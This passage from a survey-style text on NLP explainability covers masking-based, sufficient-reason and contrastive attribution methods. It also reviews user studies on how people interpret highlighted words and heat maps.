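Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated part of the problem. They used BERT, a language model originally trained largely to fill in masked words, and also showed it randomly masked texts while training it for the task. Hase and colleagues measured the effect of similar training, in which the model also saw a copy of each training text with 50 to 95 percent of the words hidden. Accuracy on normal text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points.

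The extra training also made sufficient highlights harder to find on SNLI, a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues tried many random highlights and kept the best. These preserved all of the ordinary models' confidence in the original label, but the retrained models' confidence fell by about 15 points. Evidently, the ordinary models' odd responses to blanks had helped some highlights seem sufficient. The change was small on the other datasets.

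Random masking only partly solves the problem. Hase and colleagues don't claim that it removes every influence of chance, and a search can still find a pattern of blanks that the training didn't cover. It also changes the model, so it can't explain a decision an existing model has already made.

The problem is harder with chat models. Most are autoregressive, meaning that they learn by predicting the next word, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that such models never learn to treat any symbol as missing information. The model in that paper does, because it learns by filling in masked words at every position. Current methods for other models still rely on makeshift substitutes. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a scoring method for models that reason in writing, replaces words of the prompt with the end-of-text marker, measures how much less likely the model's original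 answer becomes, and divides the drop among the words. Part of that drop could occur because a prompt full of end markers is unusual.

### Methods that state a sufficient reason

Other methods target claim 3 directly and define "enough". Anchors (Ribeiro et al., 2018) looks for a set of words that almost always keeps the label the same when the other words are replaced with sampled ones. The result is a rule, such as "When 'profit' is present, the label is nearly always Business". Anchors also favors rules that apply to many similar texts.

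*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficient reason by what happens to the unmarked words. The business headline gives a different result for each.

| Kind | What replaces the unmarked words | Is "profit" enough for Business? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A fixed blank | Yes |
| Probabilistic | Random words, with the label required to hold most of the time | Depends on how often the random words favour another label |
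| Robust | Any replacement within a stated range | No, if "chip" may appear twice |

Predict-select-verify uses the baseline kind, and Anchors uses the probabilistic kind. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network is NP-complete for the baseline kind, so no known method is fast in every case. The other two kinds are at least as hard, and even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is intractable in the worst case. Practical methods therefore use approximate searches.

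Those searches vary in quality. Hase and colleagues let each method run the model the same number of times, typically 1,000 per highlight. On five datasets, picking highlights at random and keeping the best gave highlights that were more sufficient than those from Anchors, both for ordinary models and for those trained on masked text. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anchors, which is also designed to find rules that apply to other texts. But the scoring method LIME also usually did worse than random picking. The only method that consistently did better than random picking started from ten random highlights and kept any change that improved them.

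Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a model to mark its own sufficient reason. The model reads the full text and outputs a label and a highlight together. It then reads the text again with the unmarked words replaced, and training penalises it for changing the label or marking many words. They compared two versions of this model with Anchors and with the search method from *What made you do this?*, on film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs. All figures are percentages.

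| Method | Words marked | Label kept with blanks | Label kept with random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Film reviews** | | | |
| Anchors | 1 | 40 | 89 |
| *What made you do this?* | 23 | 98 | 89 |
| Trained with blanks | 29 | 98 | – |
| Trained with random words | 50 | – | 96 |
| **Sentence pairs** | | | |
| Anchors | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| *What made you do this?* | 13 | 49 | 45 |
| Trained with blanks | 39 | 96 | – |
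| Trained with random words | 54 | – | 95 |

The Anchors highlights for film reviews were enough in 89 percent of cases by one test and 40 percent by the other, so a caption reading only "these words were enough" would be ambiguous. The table also shows that highlights that survive random replacement at least 95 percent of the time cover about half the text. That guarantee is sound, but such a long highlight doesn't narrow the text down much for a reader.

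The trained models lost less than one point of accuracy and produced a highlight in about a thousandth of a second, while the searches took 15 seconds or more. However, the trained models learn to label texts that they have cut down themselves, so, like select-predict models, they could learn to use the pattern of highlighted words as a code for the label. The scores in the table would not reveal such a code, because a highlight that used one would also keep the label the same. The code could not have caused the original decision, which came from the full text, but the highlighted words would then be enough to produce the label for a different reason than a reader assumes.

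### Scoring words for one outcome over another

A designer can also build the foil into the importance scores. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, do this inside a classifier. Just before it decides, the classifier has turned the text into a list of numbers, z, and it scores each label by multiplying z by that label's list of weights, w, and adding up the results. The difference between two labels' scores depends only on the part of z that lies along the difference between their weights. The method keeps that part and discards the rest:

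$$C(z)=\frac{u\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}u}\,z,\qquad u=w_{\text{fact}}-w_{\text{foil}}$$

The method scores a word by masking it and measuring how much the fact's share of the two labels' combined probability changes. In one experiment, researchers masked all names and pronouns in short biographies that a classifier used to guess people's occupations. When the classifier had answered "paralegal", the masking lowered paralegal's share by an average of 10.5 points against attorney, but by only 0.02 points against composer. In the data, 9 percent of paralegals and 62 percent of attorneys were men, and the classifier apparently used signs of gender to separate these two similar jobs. An ordinary highlight on "she" would show that the word mattered, but not that it mattered mainly for choosing between paralegal and attorney.

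In several of their examples, the highlight made without a foil matched one of the contrastive highlights. An ordinary highlight may therefore have an unstated foil, and readers may assume a different one.

The need for a foil is greater when a model writes text, because every word in its vocabulary is a possible alternative. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary scores tend to favour the last word, "from", which explains little beyond the "-ing". When the foil is "crying", the word "dog" stands out, and when it is "walking", "stop" does. One of their methods erases each word i in turn and computes

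$$S_i=\big[q(\text{fact}\mid x)-q(\text{fact}\mid x_{\neg i})\big]-\big[q(\text{foil}\mid x)-q(\text{foil}\mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

where q is the model's score for a possible next word, x is the prompt, and the symbol ¬i means that word i is missing. For the toy news classifier, this gives the same numbers as the last two columns of its table.

Yin and Neubig tested whether the scores picked out the words that determine which form is grammatical. In "Katherine can't help herself", for example, "Katherine" rules out "himself". Contrastive scores generally ranked such words higher than ordinary scores did, though not always. With GPT-2, the erasure method did worse with a foil than without one on some sentences where a noun had to agree with "this" or "these". Because the test compares the highlights with grammar, it is better evidence that they are plausible than that they are faithful.

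Later work has mostly refined the scoring. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) measures how much each input word adds to the score difference between two possible next words. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) compares a classifier's internal activity on one text with its activity on texts from other classes. The resulting heat maps were less faithful when the comparison texts came from the same class as the original text.

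Other methods edit the text instead of marking it. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) looks for the smallest edit that makes a model choose the foil, and *CELL your Model* (2024) changes a prompt until a chat model gives a different response, such as one that contradicts the original. Unlike the highlight on "Mexican" in the restaurant review, an edit shows the replacement as well as the original word. However, it shows only one way to get the foil, while a contrastive highlight shows what favoured the fact over the foil.

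### Whether a foil helps people

Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive scores help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and said which one GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. Some sentences came with an ordinary heat map, some with a contrastive one and some with none. The students gave 4,000 answers in total. GPT-2 had predicted the correct word in half of the cases, so a student who always picked the correct word would have scored 50 percent.

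| Explanation | Correct predictions (%) | When GPT-2 was wrong (%) | Rated useful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 48.3 | – |
| Gradient | 64.0 | 49.8 | 62.1 |
| Gradient with foil | 65.6 | 52.3 | 63.9 |
| Erasure | 63.1 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Erasure with foil | 64.6 | 52.3 | 64.9 |

Adding a foil improved predictions by about 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual significance threshold. It isn't clear which cases produced the gain. In the raw averages, it appears mainly where GPT-2 was wrong, but after adjusting for differences between students and word pairs, Yin and Neubig found it where GPT-2 was right. Either way, the students did little better than chance when GPT-2 was wrong.

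For the erasure method, the ratings improved much more than the predictions did, by 18 points. So when people find an explanation useful, that is weak evidence that they understand the model better. The set-up also suited contrastive scores, because the question offered the same two words that the explanation compared. Someone who reads a highlight without being offered two options may have a different alternative in mind, or none.

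In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) examined whether people's own highlights are contrastive. They gave people 100 biographies and asked some to mark the words that explained why the person described was, for example, a nurse. They asked others to mark the words that explained why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. People marked four words on average for the second question, compared with eight for the first. But highlights made for the two questions agreed about as well as highlights that different people made for the same question. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively by default.

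Halving the number of words is still a substantial change, and part of it fits the theory. For one surgeon, people marked "medical degree" only when they had no foil, which makes sense because a physician has one too. People given no foil may also have imagined one, since all five occupations were medical. The models' results were clearer. With only two labels, contrastive and ordinary highlights were almost identical, probably because evidence for one label is also evidence against the other. Even with five occupations, both kinds matched human highlights about equally well.

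Neither study asked people what a contrastive highlight led them to believe about the causes of a decision. Eberle and colleagues studied the highlights people make, and Yin and Neubig studied people's predictions, which can be right for the wrong reason.

A highlight can answer a reader's question only if the software also uses the reader's foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which analyses mistakes by language models, uses the model's highest-ranked alternative that would have led to a more correct answer. If none of the model's ten most likely words would have done so, the researchers look at the predictions of a stronger related model, and if that fails, they choose a word by hand. This suits a developer who knows the right answer, but a user asking for advice doesn't know it.

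*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) uses a separate model to predict what the person would have answered, and takes that answer as the foil. A highlighting tool could choose its foil the same way, though the explanations in the paper aren't highlights.

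## Rating studies of how important highlighted words seem

Readers must understand what the colours in a heat map show before they can infer causes from it. Designers usually assume that people read the colours correctly. Schuff and colleagues tested this by showing people coloured sentences and asking how important one of the words had been to the model. The answers mostly followed the colours, but the word's length, the other colours in the sentence and the reader's own opinions also affected them.

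### Random colours and a seven-point scale

For their first study, Schuff and colleagues recruited 50 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each participant saw the same 150 short sentences from English reviews, in a different order. The colour highlighting supposedly came from an AI that judged whether a review was positive or negative. For each sentence, participants rated how important they thought one word had been to the AI, from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important"). This produced 7,500 ratings.

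Software gave every word a random shade of red, with new shades for each participant, rather than colours produced by a model. Real scores depend on the words, which would have made the results harder to interpret. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) found that scoring methods give higher scores to particular words and positions in a sentence, and that these differ between methods. Random shades are unrelated to word length, but if a method gave long words high scores, it would be hard to tell whether people rated those words highly because of their colour or their length.

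To separate the influences, Schuff and colleagues used an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. It treats each rating as the visible sign of a hidden impression of importance, u, which can take any value. In simplified form,

$$u=f_1(\text{colour})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{sentence length})+\dots+a_p+b_p\cdot\text{colour}$$

Each f is a curve estimated from the data. The number a is how high person p tends to rate words in general, and b is how strongly that person responds to colour. Cut-off points turn u into a rating. In the first study, u below −1 meant a rating of 1, u between −1 and 1.31 meant a 2, and u above 9.22 meant a 7.

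If ratings depended only on colour, all the curves except the first would be flat. The analysis therefore doesn't need a correct rating to compare against. Nobody can say whether a medium red deserves a 4 or a 5, but its rating shouldn't depend on the word's length.

### What changed the ratings besides colour

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of sentences that an AI had supposedly checked for facts. In a third study, 60 new participants gave 9,000 ratings of English reviews, coloured this time by Integrated Gradients scores from a real classifier. Only 3,000 of those ratings were for ordinary colouring, because the study also tested two other displays.

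Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used the same method with English sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking AI. They analysed data from 64 participants who saw random colours and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant influence with ordinary colouring. A dash means the analysis did not include the factor.

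| Factor | Reviews, random | German, random | Reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour strength | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| How many sentences the person had seen | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Colour rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
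| Positive or negative meaning | yes | – | no | – | – |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |

Jacovi and colleagues write that capital letters mattered in both of their samples, but the p-value for the SHAP scores in their detailed results is 0.71, far from significant.

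Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings in the first study. Schuff and colleagues' test statistic was 729 for colour strength and less than 5 for every other property of a word or sentence. People can clearly read a heat map, and the other factors only shift ratings that depend mainly on colour. Participants also differed a great deal in how high they rated words overall and in how closely their ratings followed the colours.

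Word length is the only factor besides colour that mattered in all five samples. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German, which has longer words, they levelled off at about 15 letters. Ratings may rise simply because a longer word has a larger coloured box. Schuff and colleagues found no full explanation for the fall. The same core team ran both studies, so an independent replication would be useful.

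Ratings also rose gradually as people worked through the sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants avoided high ratings until they had seen how dark the colours could get. The researchers had left out practice examples to observe such changes. In German, the ratings levelled off after about half the sentences, but in the first English study they were still rising at the end. Someone who sees a single explanation of a single decision, like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, has no chance to adjust in this way.

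Many people judged a colour by comparing it with the others in the sentence. Participants rated the same shade higher when the other words were paler. One participant saw four shades in "Absolutely amazing job!", decided that "Absolutely" was the third darkest, and gave it a 3. Such comparisons aren't clearly a mistake, because a heat map seldom comes with a fixed scale, but they lead people to interpret the same medium red differently in different sentences.

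### Readers' own opinions

In the first study, participants rated strongly positive or negative words as more important than neutral words of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues conclude that readers partly answered an easier question, what would matter to them, instead of what mattered to the model. One participant wasn't sure why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". If the classifier had relied on punctuation, this reader would have underrated a fault that the heat map revealed.

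The evidence for this effect is weaker than for word length. The German study did not test it, and in the third study it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). However, participants' comments support it, and Schuff and colleagues found similar comments in the German study.

It is also less clear that these readers made an error. They were asked how important they thought a word had been, and a reader who distrusts an explanation has reason to fall back on what they already know. Participants in the first study had good reason for distrust, because the colours were random and would often have marked "the" in dark red and "horrible" in pale pink. A rating of 3 for a red full stop could mean that the reader misjudged the colour, or that they saw it correctly and didn't believe it. A clearer display would help only with the first problem.

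### What people meant by "important"

A rating shows how much influence a reader thinks a word had, but not what kind. Suppose someone rates "profit" 7 in the headline about the Taiwanese chip maker. They may wrongly believe the word was a but-for cause, or correctly believe it was a sufficient reason or favoured Business over World. The rating would be the same in each case, so it can't show whether the reader's causal belief is correct.

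Some written comments show what participants inferred about the model. In the sentence "Listened to my problem and took care of it", one participant saw a red "it" and gave the word a 7. The word seemed meaningless outside the phrase "care of it", but the spaces between the words had no colour, so this participant concluded that the AI was judging "it" by itself. They had inferred how the model worked from the way the software drew its boxes. Another participant gave a very pale surname a 1 and wrote that the AI "probably didn't even notice the last name", but a low score doesn't establish what the model took in.

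*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) draws on psychological research to argue that directing people's attention to a few features can lead them to attribute too much causal influence to those features, because they neglect the rest of the information. Ratings could also miss this error, since someone could overestimate the coloured words' influence on a decision and still rank those words in the correct order.

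Most participants were also crowdworkers, who had no decisions to make using the explanations. A developer looking for a fault or a customer disputing a decision might read them more carefully or with stronger opinions. Jacovi and colleagues say only that their results prove such distortions exist in one plausible setting.

### Replacing or correcting the colours

In the third study, each participant saw 50 sentences in each of three displays. One used ordinary colours, one used colours adjusted to counteract the distortions, and one showed each word's score as a bar. The bars all had the same width regardless of word length, and the display marked where 0 and 1 were.

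With bars, word length no longer affected the ratings. The size of the coloured area is therefore the more likely cause of the original effect. If people had rated long words highly because long words tend to carry more meaning, they should have done so with bars too. But ratings still depended on how a word's score ranked within its sentence, although Schuff and colleagues had expected a fixed scale to prevent this. Common and rare words still got different ratings, and a word's position in the sentence now mattered as well.

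The colour correction uses the statistical model from the first study to predict how people will misread each word. For a word with the original shade s and the adjusted shade s′, the predicted distortion is

$$b=u(s',x)-u(s,x_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x stands for the properties of the actual word and sentence, and x_ref for those of a neutral comparison case. If b is positive, people are likely to overrate the word, so the software makes it paler; if b is negative, the software makes it darker. In "many thanks 2scompany ...", for example, it made "thanks" paler and the dots darker. The software has to go through the sentence many times because changing one word's shade also changes how the other words rank.

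With corrected colours, ratings stayed level throughout the study. Schuff and colleagues count this as a success, but the evidence is weak because the upward drift wasn't significant with ordinary colours in this sample either. The correction also did some harm, as sentence length now affected the ratings, though it had not with ordinary colours in the same study. Word length still distorted the ratings, but in a different way, and a word's positive or negative meaning also had a clear effect.

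Correcting a heat map also raises a question of principle, because its shades no longer match the scores. The aim is to leave readers with the right impression. Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of alignment supports this, since it concerns what a reader comes to believe. But the software calculates the correction for an average reader, and the participants varied widely. For someone who already reads the colours accurately, the correction would introduce an error. Schuff and colleagues suggest that distortions caused by readers' beliefs would need a separate correction for each person.

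A designer can also describe the scores in words. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (2022) compared heat maps with descriptions made from fixed sentence templates and descriptions written by GPT-3.5. For film reviews, people rated how easy each was to understand from 1 to 7. Heat maps averaged 4.35, templates 4.67 and the GPT-3.5 descriptions 5.88. People also rated the GPT-3.5 descriptions the most helpful, but they rated the templates slightly less helpful than the heat maps.

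Readers may like the GPT-3.5 descriptions partly because they include an interpretation. Nearly half of the descriptions for film reviews, and 90 percent of those for news items, added associations that are not in the scores, such as a remark that certain words go with positive emotions. One description changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Such descriptions remove the problem of coloured areas but introduce a new source of false beliefs that is harder to notice.

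### How neighbouring words affect a rating

Readers don't take in text one word at a time, although most heat maps score it that way. Jacovi and colleagues examined how this affects ratings. Their example is a sentence about a company "headquartered in New York since its IPO". When a participant rates "York", the colour of "New" might affect the answer.

Jacovi and colleagues looked for two opposite effects. In assimilation, a word's rating moves towards the importance shown by its neighbour's colour, so a dark "New" makes "York" seem more important. In the contrast effect, which is unrelated to contrastive explanations, the rating moves away from it, so a dark "since" makes "York" seem less important. They also separated neighbours that form a phrase with the rated word from those that don't. To count as a phrase, two words had to belong together grammatically and occur together unusually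 often, as in "ice hockey".

| Neighbour | Example, with the rated word in bold | Random colours | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | New **York** | Assimilation, if the rated word has a medium shade | No clear effect |
| Left, no phrase | in **New** | Contrast | No clear effect |
| Right, same phrase | **New** York | No clear effect | Assimilation for pale words, contrast for medium shades |
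| Right, no phrase | **York** since | Contrast | No clear effect |

Neighbouring words affected the ratings in both samples, but the samples differed in which neighbours had an effect and in which direction. Jacovi and colleagues think the difference may arise because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores don't. The SHAP sample was also smaller, and its scores were less evenly spread between pale and dark.

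Several of the effects would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Each sample involved four tests, so the correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. With random colours, the p-values were 0.038 for left neighbours in the same phrase and 0.049 for right neighbours outside it, so only the contrast from left neighbours outside a phrase (p = 0.002) would remain significant. With SHAP scores, only the effect of right neighbours in the same phrase (p about 0.01) would remain. The most intuitive result, that "New" pulls "York" towards its own colour, is therefore among the less certain. Jacovi and colleagues found similar patterns with other definitions of a phrase, but they used the same ratings each time.

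If assimilation is real, the reader may be justified. Someone who gives "York" some of the importance of "New" is treating the name as a unit, and the model may do so too. If it does, the problem is the display, which colours each half of the name separately.

### Scoring phrases instead of words

Suppose a classifier adds 4 points to a label's score when a text contains both "New" and "York", and nothing when it contains only one of them. Deleting either word removes all 4 points, so a deletion method gives each word a score of 4, for a total of 8. Shapley values split the credit, giving each word 2. Neither heat map shows that one word adds nothing without the other. If the software deletes "New York" as a unit, the phrase gets a single score of 4, and the reader sees no separate scores for the two words.

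Some words or passages that matter together aren't next to each other. In Sun's example, a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence, and both mention someone called Rodney. Highlighting single words might mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but it can't show that the model matched the name in the claim with the name in the evidence. To show that, a method has to score pairs of words or pairs of longer passages.

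*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose which units of text are scored. In one example, GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish was steak tartare to a customer who didn't want to eat raw meat. When whole sentences were scored, the two containing these facts scored highest. The user then separated phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest, to see whether the model had responded to the facts themselves. The explanation's fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96, as measured by how quickly the model's answer changes when the highest-scoring parts are removed or restored.

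Boyle and colleagues had ten people make explanations with the tool. Four others, all with a background in machine learning, then compared these with explanations from two automatic methods. They chose the ones made by people 64 percent of the time, and those from the automatic methods 28 and 8 percent of the time. Four judges are very few, and choosing the explanation that seemed most helpful doesn't test whether they understood the model correctly. Users may also keep regrouping the words until the result matches what they expected. Boyle and colleagues included the fidelity measure partly to guard against this.

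A larger study found no clear preference for finer units. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), 88 machine learning practitioners saw two kinds of heat map for a model's summaries of news articles. One coloured whole sentences, and the other divided some of the sentences into phrases. Fifty-six percent of participants chose the second kind, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from an even split.

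The same study gives a reason to be careful with such judgements. Participants also compared two ways of measuring how much a summary changes when part of the article is missing. One uses the model's own probabilities, and the other uses the similarity between the old and new summaries. Between 55 and 60 percent thought the similarity measure better explained how the model had written the summary, while about 35 percent chose the probabilities, although automatic tests had not shown this advantage. Participants saw only the coloured text and could not check what the model had actually used, so their answers are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

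*Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) compares a model's scores with the parts of some texts that one person marked as important. The scores matched the person's markings more closely for phrases (rank correlation 0.66) than for single words (0.31). The paper does not interpret these figures further, because it is hard to say which phrases should have counted.

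People did not rate the importance of a particular word or phrase in any of these comparisons of words with larger units. It is therefore unknown whether colouring "New York" as a unit would remove the influence of neighbouring words, or whether neighbouring phrases would start to affect each other in the same way.

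## Studies that ask users to predict, edit or describe the model

Predictions and actions can show what a reader thinks would happen without a word, which an importance rating can't. Researchers have therefore asked people to predict a model's output, edit a text until the output changes, or describe how the model decides. Only some of these experiments used highlighted text. The others used heat maps over pictures and graphs, or importance scores for the columns of a table, which also leave readers to infer what the explanation doesn't state.

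### Comparing a heat map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a formula for what people conclude from a heat map, which they developed and tested with images, not text. In their theory, people start by assuming that an AI will decide as they would. When they see a heat map, they compare it with the maps they would draw to justify each possible decision, and shift their prediction towards the decision whose map it most resembles.

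The formula is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)},\qquad p(e\mid c,x)=\lambda\exp\big[-\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{sim}_c)\big]$$

Here x is the image, e is the heat map and c is a label. The prior, P(c | x), is how likely the reader thinks the label is before seeing the heat map. The similarity, sim, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the heat map matches the one the reader would have drawn for that label. The decay rate, λ, controls how strongly a poor match counts against a label.

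Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that the AI chose label A over label B. The heat map is not very similar to the reader's own map for A (0.2) but is fairly similar to their map for B (0.7). With these invented similarities and a decay rate of 4, the calculation is as follows.

| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Similarity | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| exp[−4(1 − similarity)] | 0.041 | 0.301 |
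| Prior times the line above | 0.033 | 0.060 |
| Belief after seeing the heat map | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The reader now thinks B is more likely. Dividing B's result by A's shows that only the difference between the similarities matters:

$$\frac{P(B\mid e,x)}{P(A\mid e,x)}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\exp\big[4\,(0.7-0.2)\big]\approx1.85$$

A heat map that resembles both imagined maps equally does not change the reader's belief, even if it describes the AI perfectly. With these priors, the similarity for B has to exceed the similarity for A by about 0.35 before the reader switches from A to B.

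Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 images, of which an image classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each image, participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given. One group of 41 saw only the images, and another group of 46 also saw heat maps. Other people drew the regions they considered important for each label, and the researchers used these drawings as the imagined maps.

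Without heat maps, people expected the AI to give the correct label in 73 percent of trials, although it had labelled only a third of the images correctly. Yang and colleagues interpret this as people projecting their own judgement onto the AI. But people may have just assumed that the AI was accurate, which would lead to the same answers when the task is easy for humans.

Heat maps brought people's predictions 14 percentage points closer to the AI's labels when the AI was wrong, but moved them slightly further away when it was right. On 33 of the 89 images, people predicted worse with the heat map than without it. The formula captured these differences well, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's answers across the images. The researchers had not planned this test in advance. The formula also had an advantage because its priors were the average answers of people who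 saw the same images without heat maps, but it still fitted the answers significantly better than the priors alone did.

The theory predicts which label people will infer, but not what they think the coloured region did. The people who drew the maps were told to enclose the object for the correct label, and "the critical regions you believe the robot attended to" for the other label. Neither instruction distinguishes a region that was enough to produce the label from one that the label depended on.

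If the formula also holds for text, an accurate highlight could push a reader towards the wrong label. For the headline about the Taiwanese chip maker, a reader might mark "profit" and "shares" to justify Business, and "chip" to justify Sci/Tech. A highlight of "profit" and "chip" is a sufficient reason for Business. But its cosine similarity, the measure Yang and colleagues use, is 0.5 with the reader's own highlight for Business and 0.71 with the one for Sci/Tech. With the same priors and decay rate as before, the reader's belief in Sci/Tech would rise from 0.2 to 0.36.

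### Readers who already know the right answer

Readers' expectations also influence their predictions when the explanation is highlighted text. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, start from the well-known psychological finding that people judge an argument partly by whether they believe what it says, not just by its logic. For example, people call the argument "all birds are animals, and no animal can fly, so birds can't fly" invalid more often than the same argument about cats, although both are valid.

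González and colleagues had 123 people predict how a model would answer questions about short Wikipedia passages. One model was usually right. The researchers had trained another to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. For example, this model would answer "recorded" when asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded.

Participants saw the model's real answer after each prediction, so they could discover the rule. Some saw only the passage, while others also saw highlights on the ten words that scored highest for where the answer began and the ten that scored highest for where it ended, though the two sets often overlapped. The table leaves out each person's first 15 questions, which the researchers treated as practice.

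| Model | Scores behind the highlights | People gave the model's answer (%) | People gave the correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right | No highlights | 45 | 46 |
| | Gradients | 79 | 81 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 84 | 88 |
| Last-word rule | No highlights | 16 | 48 |
| | Gradients | 69 | 6 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 58 | 22 |

Without highlights, people given the silly model gave the correct answer three times as often as the model's answer, even after 15 rounds of feedback. Highlights largely corrected this. But the scoring method that worked better for the good model worked worse for the silly one. Researchers who test explanations only on good models may therefore favour a method that works mainly when the model agrees with the reader.

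People sometimes followed their own expectations despite the highlights. The good model made more mistakes when passages contained extra sentences designed to fool models but not people. On these passages, people who saw gradient highlights gave the correct answer 60 percent of the time and the model's answer only 49 percent.

The successful participants may not have understood why the model chose its answers. They could see the highlights while predicting, and the highlights marked the words that mattered for where the answer began and ended. Participants could have looked for a likely answer among those words.

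In another experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the one they thought would perform better. When the good model was paired with the silly one, they chose correctly 89 percent of the time with gradients and 95 percent with Integrated Gradients. When it was paired with a model of middling accuracy, they chose correctly 85 percent of the time with gradients but 52 percent with Integrated Gradients, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. About half of their comments on the Integrated Gradients highlights in this harder comparison were complaints that the marked words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that these highlights may still have been the more faithful ones. If so, people judged the models by how plausible the highlights looked and dismissed accurate information about what the models used.

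### Editing a text to change its label

Researchers can limit the influence of expectations by choosing a task about which people have few. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used classifiers that sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. People get only about 60 percent of such reviews right, while the classifiers got 88 to 90 percent right by using subtle cues. Phrases such as "My family" seemed to be one cue for a fake review, perhaps because people who invent a stay write about themselves instead of the hotel.

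The 173 participants first guessed how the classifier had labelled a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident or changed its label. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not change what the review said about the stay. They saw the classifier's confidence update as they typed. Most groups also saw highlights, which updated too, on the 20 practice reviews, but no group saw them on the ten test reviews.

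Arora and colleagues tested a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, and another classifier based on the language model BERT. They also trained a linear "student" model to copy the BERT classifier's labels, and used the student's word weights to make highlights. One group saw these highlights and a list of the 20 words that most strongly indicated each label. The first column of figures covers both practice and test reviews, because participants guessed before they saw any highlights. The other columns cover only test reviews.

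| Classifier and help during practice | Correct guesses (%) | Fall in confidence (points) | Labels changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no help | 53.1 | 5.9 | 15.0 |
| Linear, its own word weights | 54.5 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| BERT, no help | 57.1 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 56.6 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
| BERT, student's word weights | 60.5 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
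| BERT, student's weights and word list | 55.7 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

No kind of highlight clearly improved people's guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. Arora and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal that reached a similar result with five kinds of explanation for text classifiers. Predicting a label may be too hard because it requires people to combine all the clues in a text. Arora and colleagues cite another study in which people could predict the output of a linear model with two inputs, but not one with eight. Editing a review successfully requires knowing only a few words that matter.

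The group with the word list edited clearly better than the group without help. For the other groups, the evidence of lasting benefit is weak. Arora and colleagues describe the three-point gain from the linear classifier's weights as significant at the 5 percent level, but in their detailed results it is significant only at 10 percent, with a range that includes zero. The word list may have helped because it described how the classifier treats reviews in general, whereas a highlight covers only one review and readers must guess which words will matter in the next.

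Between 43 and 67 percent of participants' first deletions and first substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20 percent if they had ignored the highlights. People treated these words as the ones to change, much as they would treat a but-for cause. The task encouraged this, though, since it asked them to change the output and the highlights were the most obvious clue. Someone who reads a highlight to decide whether to trust a label might interpret it differently.

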